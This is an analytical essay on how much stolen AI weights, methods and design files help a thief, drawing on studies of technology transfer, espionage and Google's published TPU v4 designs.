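People who warn about theft from AI companies often mean the theft of either a finished model's weights or the methods for making models. These warnings can sound alike, but weights are a poor guide to making the next model.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the best-known report on weights, drew on interviews with 32 experts. It argues that weights are uniquely valuable because they combine the results of all the computing, data and research that went into a model. To use stolen weights, a thief needs enough computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs the model's architecture, its structure before training, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

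RAND's report does not cover how to protect architecture and source code, partly because RAND considered architecture much harder to protect: many employees need to know the details, and an engineer could memorize them. This supports the view that important AI know-how can be compact, but it does not show that a thief needs the documents, since a departing engineer could take the same information without them.

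More recently, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warned that an adversary who stole model weights could erase years of technological advantage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting their weights from criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public commitment on security. The report also found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

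In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner claimed that stolen methods would help China more than stolen weights. He thought the weights of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would do little for China without "the underlying recipe". He estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year. At that rate, a two-year lead in methods is worth about ten times as much computing power, and a four-year lead about a hundred times as much. He expected American companies to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets.

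That calculation assumes that a company can use a method as soon as it has it, and that it would not have found the method by itself in the meantime. Both assumptions are generous, but the rate of progress is consistent with the 2026 RAND report's estimate that the computing needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

Aschenbrenner also wrote that a person could pass on many of the key secrets in a short conversation. If that is true, those secrets would fit on a few pages, which supports the codification view. But someone has to know which pages matter, and in a conversation the insider makes that choice. He worried about recruitment as well as hacking, and imagined a Chinese laboratory offering an employee $100 million.

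He forecast that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. Such a leak could easily stay hidden, so it is hard to say whether he was right. In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). In September the NSA, CISA and FBI accused Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models by training on those models' answers, which does not require stolen weights or files.

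Other researchers think methods deserve more protection than they get. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), companies and governments have probably neglected the security of methods even more than that of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who consulted 20 experts, make the most careful case. They found no strong connection between a method's value and how hard it is to steal. Some methods would fit in a few sentences, while a complete training system might take tens of thousands of lines of code. The attention mechanism, which lets a model weigh the relevance of each part of a text to every other part, transformed the field and is simple enough to leak in an overheard phone call.

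They also consider what would have happened if somebody had stolen reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's preferences among its answers, before its inventors published it. The thief would not have had a model to run, but could have used the technique to improve every later model. The theft would therefore have transferred know-how, which would have stayed useful for longer than a copy of the weights.

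But they say a stolen recipe is valuable only to somebody with the computing power, data and engineering talent to carry it out, and that some recipes lose their advantage within weeks. Their examples are mostly ideas about training and running models. A good engineer who hears such an idea can often try it the same afternoon on chips that already work, which nobody could do with the specification for a new chip.

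## The view that know-how stays with people and teams

Some scholars think that most of the work of turning a specification for a new chip into a working chip requires experienced people. Much of their evidence comes from attempts to copy something, often with help from its original makers.

### Seven laboratories and a laser

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser, later known as the TEA laser, that ran at full atmospheric pressure, about twice what anyone else had managed. It was small and fairly cheap, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000. Someone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days.

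In the summer of 1971, Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their scientists, and then those at the North American laboratories that had passed on the technique. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports that nobody he had spoken to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with access to unpublished papers and internal reports, though several had tried.

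The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or sent somebody to work there. Scientists often went home, built a laser that failed, and then called or visited again. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. Ding would have been in much the same position if he had tried to explain the inside of a TPU to Zhisuan's engineers.

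Collins gave an example of the problem in an interview with Physics Today. Somebody working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor, which stores the electric charge, on the bench, but the wire from there to the top electrode would then be too long for the laser to work. A visitor to another laboratory would have seen the capacitor held up close to the electrode on a metal frame. The people who drew the diagram could have explained this in a sentence, but had not thought to.

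People with a working laser sometimes did not know what made it work. One group supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very accurate. A laboratory that took this seriously found the machining impossible. Another British laboratory filed the electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thought cooperation between the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 on this problem.

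A thief might do better than these laboratories, because scientists deliberately withheld information from many of the published papers. One of the Canadians told Collins that an article contains enough to show that you have done it but never enough for anyone else to do it. Engineers who write for colleagues have no such motive to withhold information. Collins did find one unusually full article, with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, and an American university laboratory was trying to build a laser from it. Its scientists first telephoned the authors to check the measurements, then decided to make the electrodes from a different material. Collins did not yet know whether their laser would work. A thief with good documents would be in a similar position but could not call the people who wrote them.

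Collins warned that the laser probably suited his argument unusually well, because the field was new and the work was experimental. He also mentioned that a British government laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version. Very able groups could evidently do most of the work without help.

Collins found a similar pattern much later, in a case involving a measurement instead of a machine. Russian physicists had reported that their sapphire crystals went on vibrating for an exceptionally long time, and Western laboratories could not reproduce the result. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that nobody repeated the measurements successfully for about 20 years. By then, scientists from Moscow and Glasgow had visited each other's laboratories. But Collins also suggests that a small addition to the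 usual experimental report would make such results easier to repeat, so he evidently thought better documents could replace some of the visits.

### The judgement of weapons designers

In the early 1990s the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his Edinburgh colleague Graham Spinardi interviewed designers at the American nuclear weapons laboratories. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a 1995 newspaper summary of their research, they argue that the world could lose the ability to make nuclear weapons even though the physics would remain in textbooks, because designers rely on judgement they learn from experienced colleagues. If the last designers died without training successors, a later generation would have to go through something like the original invention again.

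This case resembles software more than the laser case does, because the laboratories had put much of their understanding into computer programs of up to a million lines. The designers insisted that human judgement was still needed. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that only a few dozen fully experienced designers remained in the United States, and that the number was falling fast.

The designers may have been right, though they had an interest in saying this because it was also an argument for keeping them employed. The United States had stopped full nuclear tests in 1992, so nobody could check a doubtful result from a computer program against a full test, and experienced opinion counted for more.

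The judgement has proved easier to pass on than the interviews might suggest. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?* describes how the laboratories have since trained a new generation using supercomputers and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Senior managers still say that the weapons' reliability ultimately rests on expert judgement. But unlike someone who stole the programs, the new experts could learn from people who had taken part in full tests.

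### Obstacles inside a single company

Rivalry and secrecy hindered some of the laser-builders. Units of one company have less reason to hide things from each other, but they often struggle to copy each other's methods too. *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (Szulanski, 1996) examines 122 attempts to move a successful practice from one unit to another in eight large companies, including Chevron and AT&T Paradyne. The 38 practices were all organizational routines, such as software development procedures, drawing standards and a method of costing.

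Szulanski sent questionnaires to the unit that had the practice, the unit that wanted it, and a third party, and received 271 replies. He asked about nine possible obstacles and about difficulties such as delays, overspending and unexpected problems. He then weighted the obstacles and the difficulties so that the two weighted totals matched as closely as possible. Their correlation was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match. In the table, a larger weight means that the obstacle contributed more to the match.

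| Obstacle | Weight |
|---|---|
| The recipient lacks absorptive capacity | 0.53 |
| Nobody can say exactly why the practice works | 0.34 |
| The two units have a distant or difficult relationship | 0.33 |
| The recipient lacks motivation | 0.18 |
| The organization does little to support transfers | 0.10 |
| The practice has no proven record | 0.09 |
| The recipient does not regard the source as reliable | 0.09 |
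| The source lacks motivation | 0.05 |
| The recipient is poor at making new practices stick | −0.25 |

Szulanski found that the transfer of a practice between divisions depended much less on motivation than on what the recipient already knew, how well anyone understood the practice, and how easily the two sides could talk. When transfers fail, managers usually blame motivation, citing jealousy between divisions or a reluctance to use other people's ideas.

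If know-how is this hard to transfer within one company, it should be even harder to transfer by theft, because a thief has no relationship with the source. A thief is usually very keen to learn, but on these figures keenness does not help much.

The comparison has limits. Szulanski told the companies to prefer transfers that had shown signs of difficulty, so his sample cannot be used to estimate how often transfers go badly. The failures he measured were mostly delays and disappointments, and the sample included few abandoned transfers. His main calculation used only 87 of the replies, and he considered only the three largest weights stable. The same people reported both the obstacles and the difficulties, so those who had a bad experience may have exaggerated both.

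The negative weight at the bottom of the table slightly favours the thief. Szulanski suggests that a unit that is good at making practices last has trouble giving up its old one, and a start-up has no old practice to give up. The largest obstacle, a lack of absorptive capacity, depends on who the thief is. An experienced chip company would have less of this difficulty with Google's files than another division of Chevron might have with a costing method.

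### Battleships and stealth fighters

The military technology researchers Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli make the best-known argument of this kind about espionage in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019). They think the common belief that a country can catch up cheaply by copying was true around 1900 but has become less true as weapons have become more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and has about 300,000 now. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 runs on 5.6 million.

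Each new component can interact badly with many others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of components. Engineers find and remove these faults through long trial and error, and Gilli and Gilli argue that what they learn stays mostly in their heads and in the habits of their organizations. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so even a defector could take only a fraction of the knowledge. The imitator also needs better laboratories, machine tools and staff than before to use what it gets.

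They test this on two cases. In 1906, Britain launched the Dreadnought, a battleship that made every earlier one obsolete. Germany matched it within three to five years, even though the German navy had ignored intelligence about the design and obstructed research on the turbines such a ship would need. China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s and had far more help. Its hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and took about 50 terabytes of data, including designs for American stealth fighters. China also obtained a crashed American stealth aircraft and hired engineers who had worked for Western companies. Yet its fighter, the J-20, which entered service in 2017, was easier to detect than the American F-22 and had weaker engines. China spent about $22 billion developing a fighter engine between 2010 and 2015, and a more advanced model exploded in a ground test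 in 2015.

In an interview with The Diplomat (Gady 2019), Mauro Gilli said that having stolen designs is much better than not having them. But besides the usual gaps and outdated pages, he said, the designs may not explain how to fit the parts together. Small mistakes, such as impurities in a turbine blade or slight variations in the width of a cooling hole, then matter a great deal.

Gilli and Gilli also describe two cases in which the United States tried or considered repeating its own work. It needed ten years and more than $90 million to reproduce a material for its nuclear warheads that it had made in the 1980s. Almost everyone who knew the process had left, but few records of it existed either, so this case can't show that good records would have been insufficient. In 2017 the Air Force looked into restarting production of the F-22, which had stopped six years earlier, and the estimated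 cost was about $10 billion, even though the country had all the designs. Lost know-how may explain only part of that cost, because restarting a closed production line also means replacing tools and finding suppliers.

The comparison between Germany and China is weaker than it looks. Gilli and Gilli describe both countries as starting from behind, but they credit Germany's success partly to Krupp's steel and to a chemical industry better than Britain's. China's experience of building fighters was limited to Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Germany may have copied faster because it was much closer to the frontier, and complexity may have mattered less.

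The J-20 is also a poor test of how much stolen files can help. China had been working on the aircraft for about a decade by the first of the three break-ins. By 2010 it was testing the aircraft and could no longer easily change the basic design. Gilli and Gilli stress that the J-20 took about as long as the F-22, some twenty years, but China started from a far lower level. Getting nearly as far in the same time suggests that foreign knowledge helped it a good deal. They estimate that each J-20 cost 14 to 20 percent less than an F-22, but the prices they quote, $100–120 million for the J-20 and $143 million for the F-22, give a saving of 16 to 30 percent.

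### Replies and later Chinese progress

A column in The Diplomat (2019) observed that, if the article was right, the advantage of being first in military technology might be growing when most people thought it was shrinking. Gilli and Gilli had named the political scientist Michael Horowitz among the scholars they disagreed with. He had earlier warned that military technology could become increasingly "lootable" as it drew more on commercial products. He and Shahryar Pasandideh responded that autumn in the journal that had published the article, in an exchange titled *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh, Gilli and Gilli, 2019).

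Horowitz's warning about commercial products is the most important objection for AI. Gilli and Gilli answer in the original article that a modern weapon needs skills and tools that no commercial company has. Carmakers could switch to making aircraft engines in the First World War, but nobody could do that now. This answer is good for stealth coatings but poor for AI clusters, which are themselves commercial products and contain many parts that anyone with money and an export licence can buy.

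According to Gady, the objection Gilli and Gilli heard most often was that a country with enough political will finds a way. Mauro Gilli replied that some production techniques take years of experience to master, however much a government wants them. Engineers and people in the defence industry mostly agreed with him, but political scientists mostly did not.

*Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* (2014), testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, gives theft more credit. It attributes China's better weapons to both improved manufacturing at home and foreign technology acquired through trade and espionage. Gilli and Gilli would agree that China needed its own manufacturing ability. The two accounts differ on how much the foreign technology added once China had that ability.

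China has done better since 2019 than their article led readers to expect. J-20s flew with Chinese engines at the Zhuhai air show in 2021, whereas three of the four at the 2018 show had used Russian ones. Two new Chinese stealth aircraft appeared in public in December 2024. In May 2025 Pakistan credited its Chinese-built J-10C fighters with shooting down several Indian aircraft, and India later acknowledged some losses. The Spectator's *The frightening advance of China's military capabilities* cites that battle to argue that China has caught up with or overtaken the West. Sims, Lee and Lee (2025), *Why China Has Already Caught Up With the United States?*, reverses the 2019 article's title, but it is about how to measure national power, not how China acquired its technology.

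This progress counts less against what Gilli and Gilli claimed than against a prediction that China would stay behind for a long time. They wrote that China was not destined to fail but could not catch up in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost. Twenty-five years of work and tens of billions of dollars are consistent with that claim, but so is almost any outcome other than a quick, cheap copy. Measuring what the stolen files contributed would require knowing how long China would have taken without them.

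### From lasers and jets to AI

Most of these cases involve materials, precise machining or hand-assembled equipment. Much of AI engineering, however, is software. A copied program includes details equivalent to the capacitor's position, because the computer needs every setting to run it. If the program fails, a programmer can change one line and try again in minutes.

Gilli and Gilli regard software as the hardest part of a fighter to imitate, because nobody can work out how the software behaves by looking at the aircraft. Their argument is about writing new software to match somebody else's, so it is much weaker when a thief has the source code. It applies better to Ding, whose files were mostly designs.

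The time each test takes may matter more than whether the knowledge is tacit. Suppose stolen files leave out 20 details, and a capable team needs ten attempts on average to find each one, or 200 attempts in total. The team would need about 33 hours if each attempt took ten minutes, 200 days if each took a day, and nearly four years if each took a week. Personal contact was valuable to the laser-builders partly because each failed attempt took so much work, and the weapons designers could not run a full test at all.

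Failure is also less serious in AI than in fighter engines. In a later article for The Diplomat, *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli point out that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. If a server fails during AI training, the run can restart from its last checkpoint. A rival willing to waste some computing time could therefore tolerate many faults that Google's engineers have learned to avoid.

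The best reply is that programmers can test only part of an AI system in minutes. Some faults, like Upstage's slow start, appear only on a large cluster, and others are rare. If a fault strikes each server once every three years on average, a team testing four servers will see it about every nine months, while a team running 10,000 will see it about nine times a day. The small team may not know that the fault exists, and a quick test won't reveal it.

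Tests at full scale are also expensive. At two dollars per chip per hour, a day on 10,000 chips costs $480,000, and 200 such attempts would cost $96 million. A large company could pay that and would get some useful training done between failures, but Zhisuan could not afford it. The case for experienced people is therefore much stronger for running a large cluster than for code that a programmer can try on one machine. It is strongest for designing a new chip, where a single mistake can mean waiting months for the factory to make another version.

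But the experienced people do not have to come from the company that lost the files. The British laser-builders did not all have to go to Canada, because they could learn from any laboratory that had a working laser. A company that wants to run thousands of Nvidia chips can now seek help from the many people who have done it elsewhere, including at ByteDance, but far fewer people outside Google have designed a TPU.

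## The view that stolen files help those who are nearly able already

People who hold this view think the value of stolen files depends on who has them. The same files could save one company a year of work and be useless to another.

### What a company already knows

The business scholars Cohen and Levinthal (1990) introduced the idea of absorptive capacity in *Absorptive Capacity*. They describe it as a company's ability to recognize the value of outside information, take it in, and put it to commercial use. They argue that all three depend largely on what the company already knows about related subjects. More than 10,000 papers, chapters and books cited the idea in its first 20 years, according to *Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines*.

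Part of the case for this view comes from research on how people learn to program. Students who knew Pascal learned another programming language, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did, partly because they already understood the concepts. In a different study, nearly all the students wrote new programs by imitating examples, and their success depended on how well they understood why the examples worked. Similarly, a thief who wants to adapt a stolen scheduler's source code to different chips has to understand it.

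Outside knowledge is harder for a company to absorb when it is complex or does not fit the company's needs. Google's files would be difficult for both reasons, because the system is complicated and the files describe Google's machines.

Companies mostly build absorptive capacity by doing their own research or manufacturing. Cohen and Levinthal doubt that a company can quickly gain it by hiring, because new technical staff take a long time to fit in and need colleagues who know the company's methods and problems. Having one expert explain outside technology to everyone else is not enough either, because the others must know enough to follow the explanation. At Zhisuan, Ding would have been explaining Google's technology to three employees.

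A company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back in, a problem Cohen and Levinthal call lockout. It no longer notices which developments matter, so it sees little reason to invest, and catching up becomes more expensive. Such a company could have stolen documents without recognizing their value.

Cohen and Levinthal wrote about lawful learning and tested their theory indirectly, by examining whether the incentive to learn from outsiders affects how much companies spend on research. Their test does not directly show that a strong company gets more from the same documents than a weak one does.

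### An invented example

Suppose a capable team wants to build its first AI cluster, including its own chips. The numbers below are invented. Architecture means deciding on the main parts and how they will connect, and scaling means going from a few working machines to thousands. Suppose also that when the team has both files and practitioners, each stage takes as long as it would with only the one that helps more at that stage.

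| Stage | Alone | With files | With practitioners | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 12 months | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Detailed design | 12 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Bring-up | 9 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Scaling | 9 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Total | 42 | 27 | 24 | 18 |

The stolen files save this team 15 months if it has no practitioners, but only 6 if it has already hired some, because an experienced designer remembers many of the decisions that the documents record. For the same reason, hiring practitioners saves the team 18 months without the files and 9 with them.

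Practitioners might also make the files more useful, for example by knowing which pages to ignore. If they shortened the two design stages by the same proportion with files as without, those stages would take 1.5 and 4.5 months, and the whole project would take 15 months. Files would then save a team with practitioners 9 months, still less than the 15 months they would save a team without practitioners.

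Better documents can save only a limited amount of time. Even if the files were so good that architecture and detailed design took no time, the team would still need 18 months for bring-up and scaling. With practitioners and ordinary files, it could finish the whole project in 18 months.

A weak team that cannot complete bring-up never finishes, with or without the files. With them, it gets stuck after 9 months instead of 24. The files are no use to it until it hires people who can get the machines working, and then they save the same 6 months as before. So only a strong team can use files in place of some of the people it would otherwise need.

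A slow team could still finish, however. If it needed 30 months each for bring-up and scaling, it would take 84 months alone and 69 with the files, saving 15 months, provided it could read the documents as well as the capable team. It would also need investors willing to wait almost six years.

At the other extreme, an experienced chip company might need only 4 months for architecture and 7 for detailed design. The files would save it 2 months, because it already knows most of what they contain. The greatest benefit therefore goes to a team that can finish the job but would have to spend a long time on the design. (Two months could still be worth more money to a large company than 15 months to a small one.)

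The order of the middle columns depends heavily on the invented numbers. If new practitioners took more than three months to settle in, and the team paused its work until they had, it would finish sooner with files alone. Cohen and Levinthal's doubts about hiring make a delay of that length quite plausible.

### Spies in West Germany and steel plants in China

East German espionage provides some evidence that stolen information helps stronger recipients more. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) compared what informants in the West sent home between 1970 and 1989 with changes in each industry's productivity. Espionage narrowed the productivity gap with West Germany, and the returns were particularly large in industries already closer to the West German level. Without espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower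 at the end of the Cold War. Relatively few high-quality pieces of information produced most of the benefit, so the gains may have depended heavily on recognizing them.

In an earlier draft of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2016) also found that espionage tended to crowd out East Germany's own research. If absorptive capacity comes from doing research, as Cohen and Levinthal argue, a country that steals instead gradually loses the ability to use what it steals.

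But one finding in the draft fits the theory less well. East German electronics was far behind, and espionage was vital to keeping it from falling much further behind. The industry received by far the largest share of the stolen information, so quantity may have made up for a low return on each item. A weak recipient can evidently gain something if it steals enough and a government keeps paying for the work.

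A legal transfer of technology comes closer to the invented table. In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to help China build 304 steel plants as copies of 14 Soviet ones. Each was supposed to get Soviet machinery and blueprints, and training from Soviet experts. Many deliveries were late, and in July 1960, as relations broke down, the Soviet Union withdrew its experts and stopped sending equipment. By then 98 plants had received both the equipment and the training, 91 only the equipment, and 115 neither.

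*Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) followed these plants for about 40 years. For six years, plants with only the equipment pulled ahead of plants with neither equipment nor training, but the advantage then shrank, and after 20 years it was no longer statistically significant. Plants that also had training produced about 20 percent more than the equipment-only plants after 20 years and about 50 percent more after 40. The trained plants had developed new ways to make steel and replaced the Soviet machines when these became obsolete.

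Three of the plants were meant to copy the same blast furnace plant in Volgograd. Baotou got the furnace and the training, and an expert who visited in the early 1960s found systematic quality control and good steel. At Tangshan, which got the furnace but no training, he found workers copying Soviet designs without thinking and scrapping an enormous amount of what they made. A fire destroyed the furnace intended for Taiyuan, so the plant used old Chinese equipment instead.

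This supports the idea that a recipient with little experience needs people as well as blueprints. It also suggests that the invented example understates what weak teams can do, because the untrained plants did produce steel, and for some years they produced more than plants with old equipment. But the untrained plants had working Soviet machines, which a thief would have to build. The departing experts also took their materials with them, so a lack of documents, as well as of teachers, may have held these plants back. No plant had training without equipment, so the study cannot show what practitioners would have achieved without it.

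### Files get old

These totals measure how long it takes to build a copy, not how far behind the leader the copy will be when it works. Suppose Google had been running the system for two years when the thief took the files. The capable team in the example needs 27 months to build it from files alone, so its copy starts running 51 months after Google's original did. With practitioners, the team needs 18 months and the delay is 42 months.

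If Google starts running a new system every two years and has just replaced the stolen design when the theft happens, it will replace the successor 24 months later. A team working from files alone finishes three months after that, two generations behind. A team that also has practitioners finishes only one generation behind, but falls back another generation six months later.

Stealing again does not by itself shorten the delay. A rival that always gets two-year-old files and takes 18 months to build from them will finish each copy 42 months late. To reduce the delay, it has to get newer files, build faster, or improve on the design.

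A team might even do better to ignore the old files. Practitioners who have just left Google know its current system, and in the example they could help the team build one like it in 24 months without any documents. Their knowledge starts to age the day they leave, so the team would be 24 months behind, compared with 42 if it faithfully copied the old design with their help. A sensible team would use whatever in the files was still current and ask the practitioners about the rest.

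Ding presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing in November 2023, 18 months after his first uploads. If Zhisuan had been as capable as the invented team, had plenty of money, and had started work that day from the files alone, it would have finished in February 2026, shortly after the jury convicted him. By then his oldest notes would have been 45 months old, and the designs in them even older.

Research on other thefts suggests that stolen technology matters less in fast-moving industries. Kao and Tadepalli (2025), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, studied 164 publicly known cases of espionage against American companies. The victims' revenue and research spending fell by about 40 percent within five years, but revenue fell most in industries that spent relatively little on research. Kao and Tadepalli favor the explanation that technology goes out of date faster where companies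 spend heavily on research, so a thief takes something that would soon have lost its value anyway. AI companies also spend heavily on research. However, the study measured the victims' losses, and a thief's gain could be larger or smaller.

Kao and Tadepalli also looked for gains in China. In the industries that Chinese spies targeted, American exports fell by 60 percent over ten years, while Chinese exports fell at first and then recovered, with no net gain. They suggest that Chinese firms could not make full use of what they obtained, which fits the idea of absorptive capacity. The result is shaky because Chinese exports rose in industries where the spies had failed, and Kao and Tadepalli acknowledge that this casts doubt on their estimates for China. Exports are also a poor measure of what a country can build for its own use.

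The age of stolen files matters most to a rival that wants to catch up with the leader. A company that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips because of American export rules might be glad to have a four-year-old Google design, if it is better than anything else it can get. Some of the contents will also stay useful longer than the rest. A good way to find a faulty server may still work two generations later, when the exact specification of an old chip is of little use.

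### Where the three views disagree

People who think know-how is mostly in documents and code would put different numbers in the table from people who think it stays with practitioners. Both groups could accept that experience helps, but they disagree about what documents leave out, how much the recipient's existing ability matters, how fast a team can fill the gaps by trial and error, and whether only practitioners can fill them.

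The table assumes that files contain nothing useful for bring-up or scaling. If they included test results and logs that cut bring-up from nine months to five, the team would need 23 months with files alone, one month less than with practitioners alone. A company could investigate this by checking how many of the problems its engineers had during a past bring-up were answered in its files at the time. If most were, that would favor the view that documents carry the know-how, but if the engineers mostly got unwritten answers from each other, that would favor the view that it stays with people.

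Testing how much the recipient matters would require giving the same files to teams with different amounts of experience. If all the competent teams succeeded, the files must have contained most of what they needed. If even the best team failed until a practitioner joined it, the know-how must have stayed with practitioners. The absorptive-capacity view predicts that results will vary with experience, and that the files will save the most time for moderately experienced teams.

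This view is too easy to fit to the facts afterwards. If a thief succeeds, one can say it was nearly able already, and if it fails, that it was too weak. Testing the view requires rating the recipients' ability before they start using the stolen files, perhaps by the largest cluster each has run.

Trial and error could make up for a lack of practitioners if each attempt is quick and cheap. If the team in the example could test fast enough to finish bring-up and scaling in 4.5 months each, it would take 18 months with files alone, the same as if it had hired practitioners. The best evidence would be a record of how long capable engineers take to find unfamiliar faults on a large cluster when they have no one to ask. If they usually need days, practitioners are helpful but not essential. If some faults defeat them for months, as the shape of the laser's electrodes nearly defeated one British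 laboratory, practitioners are much harder to do without.

The help might also come from someone who has never seen the original system, such as a supplier's engineer or a consultant who has built something similar, or from an AI agent that can read the stolen code. Upstage's slow start is mild evidence that this can work, since the engineers who fixed it had never seen that cluster run at 60 servers. A thief could hire people with much of the same general knowledge. If outside experts regularly got stuck on a copied system until someone from the original team explained it, that would be evidence that outside help isn't enough.

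The most direct test would use four equally capable teams, one for each column of the table. Each team would need thousands of chips, which hardly anyone could afford. A trial with 64 chips per team would be much cheaper but would not reveal the faults that appear only at full scale.

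## What the documents of an AI computing cluster leave out

No one is likely to run an experiment that gives four teams thousands of chips each to measure how useful documents are. But Google has published descriptions of several of its systems, and outsiders' attempts to build from them give a rough idea of what a thief could do with the internal files.

Building a system from a published paper is a harder test than building it from a company's own files, because the paper contains much less. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes a whole supercomputer in 14 pages, whereas Ding took 14,000 pages. Google also publishes late. It had used TPU v4 since 2020, and it usually writes about a system only once the system is in production use. If outsiders can build something from a paper, a thief with the internal files should be able to as well, but if they fail, the files might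 still have been enough.

Google has continued to disclose newer designs. *TPU Rack Overview* (Makhija, 2025), a public tutorial, describes the racks for Google's Ironwood TPU. Its slides are marked "Proprietary + Confidential". Ding's lawyers had complained that Google put such labels on things that were plainly not secret.

### The chip

Jouppi and colleagues list the main parts of the TPU v4 chip and their sizes. The chip has 22 billion transistors and two TensorCores, which share 128 megabytes of memory. Each TensorCore has four units that multiply matrices in 128-by-128 blocks. The SparseCores take up only about 5 percent of the chip's area.

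A design team could copy these choices and avoid a lot of debate. It would still have to write the detailed logic, arrange the transistors, and check the result before a factory could make anything. The files in the Ding case were more detailed than the paper, but apparently did not include a layout. The paper's design also presupposes a factory that can make chips on a 7-nanometre process, a supplier of fast stacked memory, and liquid cooling.

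A chip's efficiency depends a good deal on the factory that makes it. TPU v4 does 2.7 times as much work per unit of energy as TPU v3, and Jouppi and colleagues attribute about 40 percent of the improvement to the newer manufacturing process. A company without access to a factory that uses that process would lose that part of the improvement, however good its documents were. The rest came from design work such as clock gating, which stops the clock signal to idle parts of the chip. A team with a different chip has to work out for itself which parts to stop and when, even if it has read that Google used clock gating.

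A specification is also a poor guide to how fast a chip will run. On paper, TPU v4 can do only 10 percent more arithmetic per second than a chip from the British company Graphcore, but it was more than four times as fast on two standard tests with systems of equal size. Nvidia's A100 has a 13 percent higher peak speed than TPU v4 but was slower on the same two tests.

The designers of TPU v4 could not explain everything they measured. The A100 used 30 to 90 percent more power than TPU v4, and Jouppi and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the TPU's larger on-chip memory, but write that they can't be definite without more work. Stolen files could not have contained a full explanation, because the engineers did not have one.

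Chip designers also have to guess what people will want to run in several years. Google began designing TPU v4 two years before OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, the model that made large language models popular with researchers. Recurrent neural networks, an older type of model, made up 21 percent of the work run on TPU v3 in 2019 and 2 percent of the training on TPU v4 in 2022. Jouppi and colleagues note that special hardware for those networks would have been little use. Someone who copies the design benefits from Google's good guess but gets no help predicting what the next chip will need to run.

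### The network between the chips

Each rack holds 64 chips, which electrical cables join into a cube with four chips along each edge. Every face of the cube has 16 optical links. Each link shares a switch with the matching link on the opposite face, so a cube connects to 6 × 16 ÷ 2 = 48 switches. Each switch has 128 working ports, enough for two links from each of 64 cubes. Together, 64 cubes make a cluster of 4,096 chips.

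Inside a switch, tiny mirrors turn to send light from one fibre to another. A training job needs all its machines at once, so if one fails, software can redirect the light to a different cube of 16 machines. Suppose each of the cluster's 1,024 four-chip machines works 99 percent of the time, and that they fail independently. All of them will work at once only 0.003 percent of the time, so a cluster with fixed cables could hardly ever run a job on every chip. But all 16 machines in a cube will work about 85 percent of the time, which leaves an average of 54 working cubes, or nearly 3,500 chips, for the switches to connect.

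These figures fit Google's experience. *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah et al., 2024) reports that availability stays high for jobs of up to about 50 cubes and drops for larger ones.

So a reader can reconstruct the plan of the network on paper, and the reason for it, but making the switches is harder. Other researchers had suggested switches with tiny mirrors for supercomputers by 2009. Jouppi and colleagues believe that Google built the first commercial supercomputer to use optical switches, and they describe the earlier work as paper designs or small demonstrations. They thank Google's optics team for continuing to improve the parts "after other organizations gave up", which suggests that the work took years of trial and error despite the published proposals. But few other organizations had any use for such switches on this scale, so they may have given up because they had little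 reason to continue, not because they lacked the know-how.

The published account of the network also omits some reasons. Data normally crosses the network one dimension at a time, in a fixed order. To get around a broken link, it may first take a single step in another direction. Zu and colleagues say the order of these extra steps must be the reverse of the normal order, or the traffic can lock up, with every packet waiting for another to move. They leave out the explanation as beyond the scope of the paper, but mention that the design of the switches on the chip influenced the method. An engineer could easily copy the rule, but the paper wouldn't help them decide whether it still held for switches that worked differently. Google's internal documents very likely give the reason.

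Engineers can learn other details only by measuring. On an ordinary grid, losing one optical switch removes one link in 16 along a face, which should leave about 94 percent of the network's capacity for the heaviest kind of traffic. Google measured 92 percent on 64 chips. On 128 chips in a "twisted" arrangement, where some links connect to shifted positions, traffic moved nearly 2 percent faster with one switch missing than with all of them working. Zu and colleagues take this as a reminder that their mathematical model for choosing routes only approximates the real machine.

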